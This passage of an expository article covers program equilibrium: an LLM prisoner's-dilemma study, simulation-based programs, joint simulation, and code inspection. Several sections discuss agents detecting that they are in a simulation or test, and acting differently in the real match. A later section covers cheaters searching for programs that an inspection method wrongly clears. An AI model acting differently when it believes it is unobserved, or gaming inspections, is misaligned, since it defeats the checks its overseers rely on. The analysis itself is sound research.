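*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to a similarity score when they choose their own moves. The researchers told nine models that they would play a single prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a given similarity to themselves, from 0 to 100 per cent. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

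Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, in seven out of ten trials, then less at higher scores until it stopped cooperating. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium to describe the reasoning behind much of this behaviour. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b. In the running example, a player who considers abandoning mutual cooperation then expects 6(1 − b) + b, or 6 − 5b, so cooperation is an equilibrium if b is at least 1/5. The formula is the same as for a detection rate q without false alarms, but in a program game, submitting a different program changes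 the report and so changes what the other program does. Here the score is fixed before either model chooses, so defecting doesn't alter it. A model therefore has a reason to cooperate if it treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, but not if it counts only the effects of its choice.

Cooperation also hardly changed with the kind of questions the researchers used to measure similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were pure noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. These signals have the same distribution whatever the other agent is like, so p equals q and an agent that always defects would benefit from the cooperation they induce. The problem remained when the models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's answers and reasoning, because they consistently rated the other model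 as highly similar to themselves. This made cooperation more consistent, but a model that rates nearly every agent as similar will also miss many that intend to defect.

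## When is a single game between programs equivalent to a repeated game?

A test deters cheating only if the program being tested can't distinguish it from the real match. The closest possible test is to run the other program on the input it will receive in the match, which is the tester's own program. But if both programs do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever chooses a move. Because of this infinite regress, Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that search for proofs instead. A little randomness also removes the regress, and makes the single game behave much like a repeated one.

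### Tit-for-tat without a second round

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld proposed a program, called an ε-grounded program, that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose that A and B both submit this program with ε = 0.05. A's program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates B's program, which does the same with A's program, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of ending it, so the chain is certain to end, after 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, back to A's real program. B's real program goes through a separate chain, usually of a different length, and also cooperates, so each player gets 5.

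A program that always defects gets 6 if the ε-grounded program cooperates without looking, and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 1 + 5ε, so it gains nothing by defecting if ε is at most 4/5. Defecting only some of the time is no better, because the average payoff is linear in the probability of defecting. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives the limit of 2/3 that Oesterheld reports.

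The chain of simulations is a game of tit-for-tat when read from the deepest simulation outward. The deepest simulation is round 0, in which the program cooperates without having seen anything. Each later round copies the move before it, and the real move comes last. The real move falls in round t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ. In a repeated game, round t has weight (1 − δ)δᵗ in the total payoff. These are the same if δ = 1 − ε, so ε acts like the chance that a repeated game stops after each round. Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.95 gets 6 once and 1 from then on, for a total payoff of 1.25. A defector also averages 1.25 against the program with ε = 0.05. The simulated rounds yield no payoff and matter only because they influence the real move.

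The program responds to the other program's behaviour, so an extra space in the other program's code makes no difference. Oesterheld proved that it also cooperates with DupocBot and several other programs that look for proofs. Like tit-for-tat, it cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated anyway, so it misses the chance to exploit them.

The same method converts any repeated-game strategy that consists of an opening move and a response to the opponent's last move, such as generous tit-for-tat. The program makes the opening move with probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent and responds to its move. The method doesn't cover win-stay, lose-shift, which also depends on the player's own last move, or permanent punishment, which depends on the whole history. A program would need several simulations to follow either strategy, and each of those would start several more. If every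 run starts two others with probability 0.95, the process has only about a 5 per cent chance of finishing.

### Simulating a whole history

Cooper and colleagues overcame this limit by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program gets an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. In the simplest version, all programs get the same list. A program works out which round it is in by counting how many numbers come before the first one below ε.

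For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before 0.02, so the program is in round 3. To reconstruct round 2, it runs every program, including itself, on the list with the first number removed. Removing two numbers gives round 1, and removing three gives round 0, where the programs make their opening moves without running anything. The program now has a complete record of rounds 0 to 2 and can use any repeated-game strategy to choose its move in round 3. A simulated program's list doesn't show that numbers were removed from the front, so the program has no way to detect that its round isn't the real one.

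Each simulation starts simulations of its own. With two players, a program in round 3 needs 26 runs, and a program in round 19, the average round when ε = 0.05, needs more than a billion. Nearly all of these runs are duplicates, so a program that stores its results needs only 6 runs in round 3 and 38 in round 19.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players when the programs share random numbers. For every feasible outcome that gives each player more than its hold-down level, there is an ε small enough to make it a program equilibrium. This includes outcomes that require a shared coin toss, which Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out.

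A program might also use private random numbers to behave differently in the match than in simulations. Cooper and colleagues' programs therefore treat any use of private randomness as a deviation and punish it. This rule may be hard to agree on. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions a program that has to choose a password, for which private random numbers are better than numbers everyone can see.

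The players can generate shared random numbers without a central source. Each can put its own random numbers in its program, and the programs can add them together and keep only the part after the decimal point. As long as the others choose their numbers uniformly, no player can influence the distribution of the result.

### When each program has its own random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to simulate the others using its own. Cooper and colleagues use an example of three pirates dividing gold to show what can go wrong. If all three cooperate, each gets 10 pieces. If the first pirate defects, it gets 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. With shared random numbers, the other two pirates see the same simulated history and can hire lawyers together, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

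With private numbers, the first pirate can submit a program that defects three quarters of the time. Each of the others has at most a three-quarters chance of seeing this in simulation, independently of the other. Simulating more rounds doesn't improve their chances, because the first program can base its choice on a number that stays the same in all the rounds that another program simulates. If each hires a lawyer after seeing a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 from cooperating.

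Cooper and colleagues prove that no other design solves this problem if programs learn about one another only by running each other and have no shared randomness. Simulation alone therefore can't reproduce Tennenholtz's full folk theorem, which relied on comparing the programs' texts.

The running example avoids the difficulty because its payoffs are additive, so whether the players punish at the same time doesn't matter. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness. It covers every outcome that players can reach by choosing independently and that gives each player more than its hold-down level. In the running example, these outcomes are all the feasible payoff pairs in which both players get more than 1.

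Shared random numbers act roughly like a public signal in a repeated game, since every program acts on the same record. With private random numbers, each program has its own record, as in private monitoring. However, each private record correctly shows what the other programs would do with a different set of random numbers, and if their moves in each round don't depend on chance, all the records agree on the rounds they have in common. If programs can misread what they simulate, their records may differ even when they share random numbers, because each may make different errors.

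Programs can also observe the same choice more than once, which players in a repeated game cannot do. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, one player can keep 3 or send it to a second player, who receives 6 and can return 4 or keep everything. Suppose the second player's program keeps everything a quarter of the time. If the first player's program runs it once and sends the money only if it returns 4, the second player averages 2.25, more than the 2 from always returning 4. If the first player's program runs it twice and requires a return both times, the second player averages only 1.69. The second player therefore does best to submit a program that always returns 4. That program doesn't need to simulate anything, so the first player's program can run it any number of times.

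### A simulation that both players watch

Players can also get a shared record by watching one simulation together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that simulates two AI agents playing the prisoner's dilemma and shows the result to the real agents before they choose.

A single simulation doesn't make cooperation possible. The simulated agents are shown nothing, so agents that have watched a simulation know that they are real. They defect because nobody will respond to what they do. Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents may also watch a simulation, whose agents may watch another, and so on. Each time, the device runs a further simulation with probability δ and otherwise runs none, so the nesting eventually stops.

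The deepest simulation finishes first and corresponds to round 0 of a repeated game. The agents one level up see its result and play round 1. The real agents play the last round, and only their moves have payoffs. The last round is round k with probability (1 − δ)δᵏ, which is the weight of round k in the repeated game. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, and Kovarik and colleagues obtain the usual folk theorem.

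The single game and the repeated game match only in their average payoffs. If two players take turns defecting alone in a long repeated game, each averages about 3 per round. In the single game, one player gets 6 and the other gets nothing, and which player gets the 6 depends on where the nesting stops.

The equivalence also holds from an agent's point of view. However many simulations it has watched, an agent is real with probability 1 − δ. Suppose both agents defect once they have seen any defection. An agent that defects first gets 6 if it is real. If it is simulated, its defection leads the real agents to defect, for a payoff of 1. Its expected payoff is 6(1 − δ) + δ, the same as for a first defection in the repeated game. At δ = 1/5, this equals the 5 from cooperating, so even an agent that is 80 per cent sure of being real has no reason to defect.

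Philosophers disagree about how agents should assign probabilities to being in one of several identical situations. Kovarik and colleagues found that most proposed methods agree in this case, because an agent knows how many simulations it has watched by the time it acts, and each number occurs at most once.

Joint simulation can also support unfair agreements. For example, one agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other agrees to cooperate while the first defects whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect the worst outcomes to be unlikely in practice, because players must choose to take part and wouldn't if they expected to do worse than in the ordinary game.

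### What happens when programs misread simulations

The results so far assume that programs read simulated moves correctly. The following calculation adds errors to the ε-grounded program. Suppose that a program misreads each simulated move with probability η, and let c be the probability that each of two copies cooperates. A copy cooperates without looking with probability ε. Otherwise it cooperates if it sees cooperation, whether it reads a cooperative move correctly or misreads a defection. So

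c = ε + (1 − ε)[c(1 − η) + (1 − c)η],

which gives

c = (ε + (1 − ε)η) / (1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 2η)).

If ε and η are both 0.05, the programs cooperate 67 per cent of the time and each player gets 3.69. As ε approaches 0, the chains get longer and errors accumulate, so cooperation falls towards one half and the payoff towards 3, which is also what tit-for-tat players average in the long run when they misread each other's moves. With η still at 0.05, the programs average 4.05 if ε is 0.1 and 3.18 if it is 0.01, the same averages as tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.99.

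Forgiveness has the same benefit as in the repeated game. The table shows a player's payoff from each of three programs when the opponent uses an ε-grounded program that forgives some of the defections it observes. Both error rates are again 0.05.

| Probability of forgiving | Cooperation between copies | Submit the same program | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 3.69 | 1.49 | 4.76 |
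| 1/3 | 93% | 4.71 | 2.99 | 4.84 |
| 0.77 | 99% | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.94 |

If programs forgive one in three observed defections, cooperation rises to 93 per cent and defecting still lowers a player's payoff by 1.72. But a player would gain 0.13 by submitting a program that always cooperates, so two copies of the forgiving program are not quite an equilibrium. Unconditional cooperation would not last either, because the other player could then defect and get 6.

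This is the problem of private monitoring again. Commitment removes it in Block and Levine's model, because a player who deletes the punishment has a different code and may therefore cause a bad report. An ε-grounded program looks only at the other program's move, so it cannot penalise a missing punishment. A player can therefore gain by dropping the punishment, because its program then no longer sets off retaliation after false alarms.

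The gain disappears when programs forgive with probability

1 − 1/[5(1 − ε)(1 − 2η)],

or 77 per cent in this example. This is the formula for generous tit-for-tat with δ = 1 − ε, and the payoff of 4.94 is the same as well. As in the repeated game, the equilibrium then depends on players being indifferent.

Players of a repeated game have to take δ as given, whereas programmers can choose ε. Cooperating without running the simulation has the same effect as forgiving whatever it shows, so a program that never forgives but has an ε of 0.78 also gets 4.94. It runs fewer than one simulation on average, instead of 19. Long chains therefore don't help this program and only give errors more opportunities to spread.

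Longer chains can be valuable if both players see the same errors. Kovarik and colleagues assume their device shows simulated moves accurately, but the equivalence depends only on the order of the rounds and on which of them determines the payoffs. The equivalence would still hold if the device were noisy, and joint simulation would then be a repeated game with imperfect public monitoring. With a separate report on each agent and δ close to 1, the agents could get average payoffs of almost 5 each, as in the folk theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues. Transfers between players require a long series of rounds, which simulation would provide within a single game.

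### What the equivalence requires

Each program must be able to run the other, many times if ε is small, but it doesn't have to understand the other's code. Cooper and colleagues see this as an advantage of simulation over proof, because it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network.

To simulate a whole history, the players must also agree on details such as the value of ε. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains that programs with different values of ε still finish running, but their interaction no longer corresponds to a repeated game. However, two instances of the simpler program that copies one move still cooperate when their values of ε differ.

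Above all, a simulated program must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues discuss two objections to this assumption. One is that indistinguishable simulations may be impossible in principle, for example if an agent can tell whether it is conscious and simulations cannot be conscious. The other is that, in practice, a capable agent might always find some experiment that exposes a simulation.

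Imperfect concealment may be enough, as it is with a single test. The requirement is only slightly stricter here, because an ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates without running its opponent. With ε = 0.05, a program that always recognises the real match gains nothing by defecting there if it also defects in at least 21 per cent of simulations. The equivalent threshold for tests is 20 per cent.

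A known limit on the number of rounds would also let agents work out that they are real. If a device can never nest more than 100 simulations, agents that have watched 100 know that they are real and defect. Agents that have watched 99 can't prevent this, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies down to agents that have watched none. There is also a last possible round if the shared random numbers are generated from a seed of limited length. Cooper and colleagues hope that with a long enough seed, finding that round would take too much computation to be worthwhile, and they point out that the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the seed gets longer.

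## Can more inspections or more rounds make up for a poor reading?

Simulation can give programs many rounds of evidence, but only if they can run each other and neither can tell a simulation from the real match. A program that can only read the other's code, and reads it badly, might instead read it many times and judge all the reports together. Players in repeated games can similarly judge a block of rounds together.

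### Judging a block of rounds

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied a principal who hires an agent and sees whether each period's work succeeds, but not how much effort the agent makes. Effort makes success more likely, but bad luck can still cause failure. If they deal only once, the principal has to tie pay to results to get the agent to work. This exposes a risk-averse agent to luck, so both could do better if effort were visible.

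Under Radner's review strategy, the principal pays a fixed wage for R periods and then counts the successes. The agent passes if the count is no more than B below the average that efficient effort would produce. A new review then begins, but after a failure the principal and agent first spend a number of periods in the inefficient one-period arrangement.

The margin B has to allow for bad luck without allowing much shirking. Random variation in the count grows in proportion to √R, so Radner lets B grow faster than √R but slower than R. Suppose efficient effort succeeds 80 per cent of the time and B is R^(3/4). Over 10,000 periods, the margin is 10 per cent of the periods, and an agent who works efficiently throughout fails at most 0.16 per cent of reviews. Over a million periods, the margin is 3.2 per cent, and the failure rate is at most 0.016 per cent. Radner proves that if both parties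 are patient enough, review strategies of this kind are equilibria with payoffs as close to efficient as desired.

The agent also sees the successes and can adjust its effort in response. It has no reason to work for the rest of the review once it has met the quota or fallen too far behind to catch up. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty longer for a larger shortfall, but leaves open whether these changes would produce the best possible equilibrium.

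The same thing happens in the running example. Take a signal with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and suppose that a player fails a 100-round review after 25 or more bad reports. A player who cooperates for the first 80 rounds expects eight bad reports. If it has eight and then defects in all of the last 20 rounds, it fails only if at least 17 of those rounds produce bad reports, and the probability of that is 0.13 per cent. The player gains 1 in each of those rounds at almost no risk.

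### Withholding the reports

Abreu and colleagues examined the delay before players learn the signals that have accumulated. Under perfect monitoring, shortening this delay has the same effect as lowering the interest rate, which makes players more patient. Under imperfect monitoring, the two changes have different effects, and a longer delay can help because players can't take advantage of a good record if they don't know they have one.

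To see why, suppose both players see one shared signal, again with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5. The best symmetric trigger strategy gives each player 4.75. Now suppose they learn the signals only after every third round, and may switch to permanent defection only if all three were bad. A single defection raises the probability of three bad signals from 0.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio is still 5, but the same threat now deters defection in all three rounds, so the players lose payoff to false alarms once per block instead of once per round. At δ = 0.99, they need to switch after only about two thirds of the blocks with three bad signals, and each player gets 4.92.

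Pooling would fail if the players saw each signal as it arrived. The first signal is good 90 per cent of the time, and after a good signal they could both defect for the rest of the block without risking the punishment. Pooling also requires a harsher penalty, because three bad signals in a row are rare even after a defection. If the punishment required four bad signals in a row, even certain and permanent defection would be too weak a threat at δ = 0.99.

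Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) explain in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* why the gain from delay is so large in games like this. The signal doesn't identify the defector, so players can't avoid the loss by transferring payoff. When signals do identify the defector, withholding them adds little for patient players, because the evidence becomes more precise but the rewards and punishments must be larger, which wastes more payoff.

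For a game with finitely many moves, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the loss with public signals shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ). Withholding signals can reduce the loss further by at most a factor proportional to √(−log(1 − δ)). If δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, greater patience alone cuts the loss to a tenth, while √(−log(1 − δ)) rises only from 2.1 to 3.0.

### Inspecting the same program many times

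Pooling inspections can help more in a single program game. When p = 0.2, cooperation in the running example requires a detection rate q of at least 0.36. One poor inspection with q = 0.3 therefore isn't enough, because a constant defector would get 4.5 and a conforming player only 4.2.

Suppose instead that each program inspects the other several times, with independent errors, and returns a bad verdict if the number of bad reports reaches a threshold. The table shows the resulting error rates and the payoff to each player when programs punish just enough of the bad verdicts to deter defection.

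| Inspections | Bad reports needed for a bad verdict | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 (cannot deter) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 3.70 |
| 25 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 4.64 |
| 25 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 4.87 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 4.98 |

Two inspections are enough for some cooperation. With 25 inspections and a threshold of seven, the false alarm rate is about the same as with one inspection, but the detection rate more than doubles. A threshold of nine misses two out of three deviations but gives a higher payoff because false alarms are rare. As with prices in a cartel, it is better to punish often when the evidence is most incriminating than to punish occasionally on weaker evidence.

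All 25 reports concern the same submitted program, so a player who deviates by submitting a different program raises the chance of a bad report in each one. The probability of seven or more bad reports rises from 22 to 66 per cent. In a repeated game with the same signal, a player who defects in one round out of 25 affects only one report, and that probability rises by 1.6 percentage points. The inspections also take place before the match, so a deviator gains nothing while the evidence accumulates.

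### Errors that inspections share

These gains depend on the errors being independent. Radner's analysis also assumes that luck in one period is independent of luck in the next. He notes that his analysis would not carry over in general if the agent observed a random event at the start that affected payoffs throughout.

At one extreme, repeating an inspection that uses no randomness leaves p at 0.2 and q at 0.3, and cooperation remains impossible.

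For an intermediate case, suppose that the method misunderstands one program in ten and does so at every inspection. A misunderstood program that conforms gets bad reports 30 per cent of the time, and one that deviates gets them only 20 per cent of the time. With 25 inspections and a threshold of seven, the payoff falls from 4.64 to 4.48. More inspections remove the independent errors but not the shared ones, so the false alarm rate can't fall below 10 per cent while the detection rate approaches 90 per cent. The payoff therefore levels off at 4.90. For a shared error rate of s, the limit is

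5 − 4s/(5 − 9s),

and cooperation is impossible if s is above 4/9.

Shared false alarms are easier to deal with than shared missed detections. The players can run the inspection beforehand on the program they mean to submit, and agree on a different version if the method misreads it. But a player who wants to cheat can use the same trials to find a cheating program that the method wrongly clears, and further inspections then only make that program more certain to pass. A second method that misreads different programs would be more useful than many more readings with the first.

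### Combining a reading with several rounds of play

Players who meet for several rounds can use a much poorer reading. Block and Levine consider an undiscounted prisoner's dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds, T. Without code reading, cooperation unravels from the last round back to the first, as it does under a known limit on nested simulations.

Now suppose that each player receives one report on the other's code before the first round, and that reports on conforming players are never bad (p = 0). Under the code, a player who receives a bad report defects in every round, and one who receives a clean report cooperates until the other defects.

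A deviator does best to cooperate until the last round and then defect. In a two-round game, this yields 5 + 6 = 11 if the other player's report is clean and 0 + 1 = 1 if it is bad. The deviator's average payoff is therefore 11 − 10q, where q is the detection rate. A player who conforms gets 10, so a detection rate of 1/10 is enough to deter deviation, compared with 1/5 in a single-round game.

Over T rounds, where T is at least 2, a clean report gives the deviator 5T + 1 and a bad one gives it T − 1. Conforming gives 5T, so deviation doesn't pay if

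q ≥ 1/(4T + 2).

Ten rounds require a detection rate of 2.4 per cent, and a hundred rounds require only 0.25 per cent, because the deviator can still gain only 1, in the last round, but risks losing the benefits of cooperation in all the earlier rounds. Block proves a more general result for two players who see each other's moves. It concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, which remain equilibria after every history. If conforming players never get bad reports, code reading can reproduce any such equilibrium of an infinite game in a finite version of the game. The required detection rate falls towards zero as the finite game gets longer.

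False alarms limit how much extra rounds can help. If p is 0.1 and the players use the same code for ten rounds, cooperation now requires a detection rate of about 20 per cent. This requirement never falls below 19 per cent, however many rounds they play. A false alarm for either player also ruins the whole game, so the average payoff per round is only 4.28.

The players can avoid most of this loss by acting on the report only in the last round. A false alarm then spoils just that round, and they average 4.96. But they need a detection rate of 28 per cent, the same as in a single game.

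### Making approximate equilibria exact

Code reading can also stop players from slackening when they have a good record. According to Block and Levine, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1991 that patient players with private signals can come close to a wide range of payoffs in approximate equilibria, where a player can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating. For example, a player who knows that its opponent has seen very favourable signals could safely defect for a while. These equilibria are simpler than the exact ones that depend on indifference, but they don't explain why a player would pass up the gain.

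Block and Levine's theorem gives a reason. Suppose that any departure from the agreed code raises the probability of a bad report to some other player by at least a fixed amount D, which can be very small. When there is evidence against a player, the others sometimes switch to another approximate equilibrium that is slightly worse for that player. By conforming, a player gives up at most a small gain and avoids a small added probability of a larger loss.

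For instance, suppose slackening is worth 0.001 per round and D is 1 per cent. A punishment that lowers the suspect's payoff by slightly more than 0.1 per round is enough. If conforming players get a bad report 5 per cent of the time, the punishment lowers their average payoff by only about 0.005 per round.

As players become more patient, ε shrinks towards zero while D stays the same, so even a very weak reading is eventually enough to outweigh the temptation to deviate. The resulting equilibrium is strict, so every deviation makes a player worse off. Refusing to punish also counts as deviating from the code, so players don't have to be indifferent about punishing, as they do under generous tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem covers feasible payoffs above 1 for each player.

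### When the report arrives

In these models, players receive their reports before play begins. Block also considers reports that arrive during the game. In a finitely repeated game with two patient players who see each other's moves, even a report that arrives just before the last round can support approximately any feasible payoffs above the hold-down level. This late report must be accurate enough to deter defection in the last round, and cooperation in the earlier rounds then follows. An earlier report can work with a lower detection rate because more rounds remain for punishment.

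A late report is useless if a deviator can end the game first. In what Block calls a splitting game, each player can leave at any time and take a share of a surplus. If both leave at once, each also pays a cost, which discounting makes smaller the later they leave. Suppose a share is worth 5 whenever a player takes it, the cost is 2 and δ is 0.9. Two players who leave together in period 0 get 3 each, and two who wait until period 10 get 4.30 each. But a player who leaves alone in period 0 gets 5 and ends the game before any later report can expose the deviation. Block proves that in such games both players leave immediately unless the reports arrive before the first move.

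If the reports arrive in time, the agreed code can respond to a bad report by leaving at once, which reduces a deviator's payoff from 5 to 3. Without false alarms, the players in this example can then wait until period 10 if the detection rate is at least 35 per cent. Timing also matters in a single program game, as it does in the splitting game, because a report that arrives after the programs have moved can't deter anything.

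### Sharing reports

In a larger group, each player may be able to read only a few of the others. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, let players publicly announce their observations before moving. If at least two others observe each player and these observers' reports contain no errors, every outcome that gives all players at least their hold-down levels is an equilibrium outcome.

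One observer isn't enough, because a player who has been caught could accuse the observer in return, and the other players wouldn't know which one to punish. With two observers, the deviator faces two accusations and can't produce two against either observer. Players report truthfully because the code also covers what they announce, so a player who plans to lie has departed from the code, and that player's observers will detect this.

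Requiring two accusers would also filter out false alarms if the reports were noisy. Suppose that three observers read a program, each with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and that their errors are independent. At least two of them would get a bad report on only 2.8 per cent of conforming programs, but still on half of those that deviate. In the running example, this would raise the best payoff from 4.81 to 4.95. If all three observers used the same method and made the same errors, the payoff would stay at 4.81.
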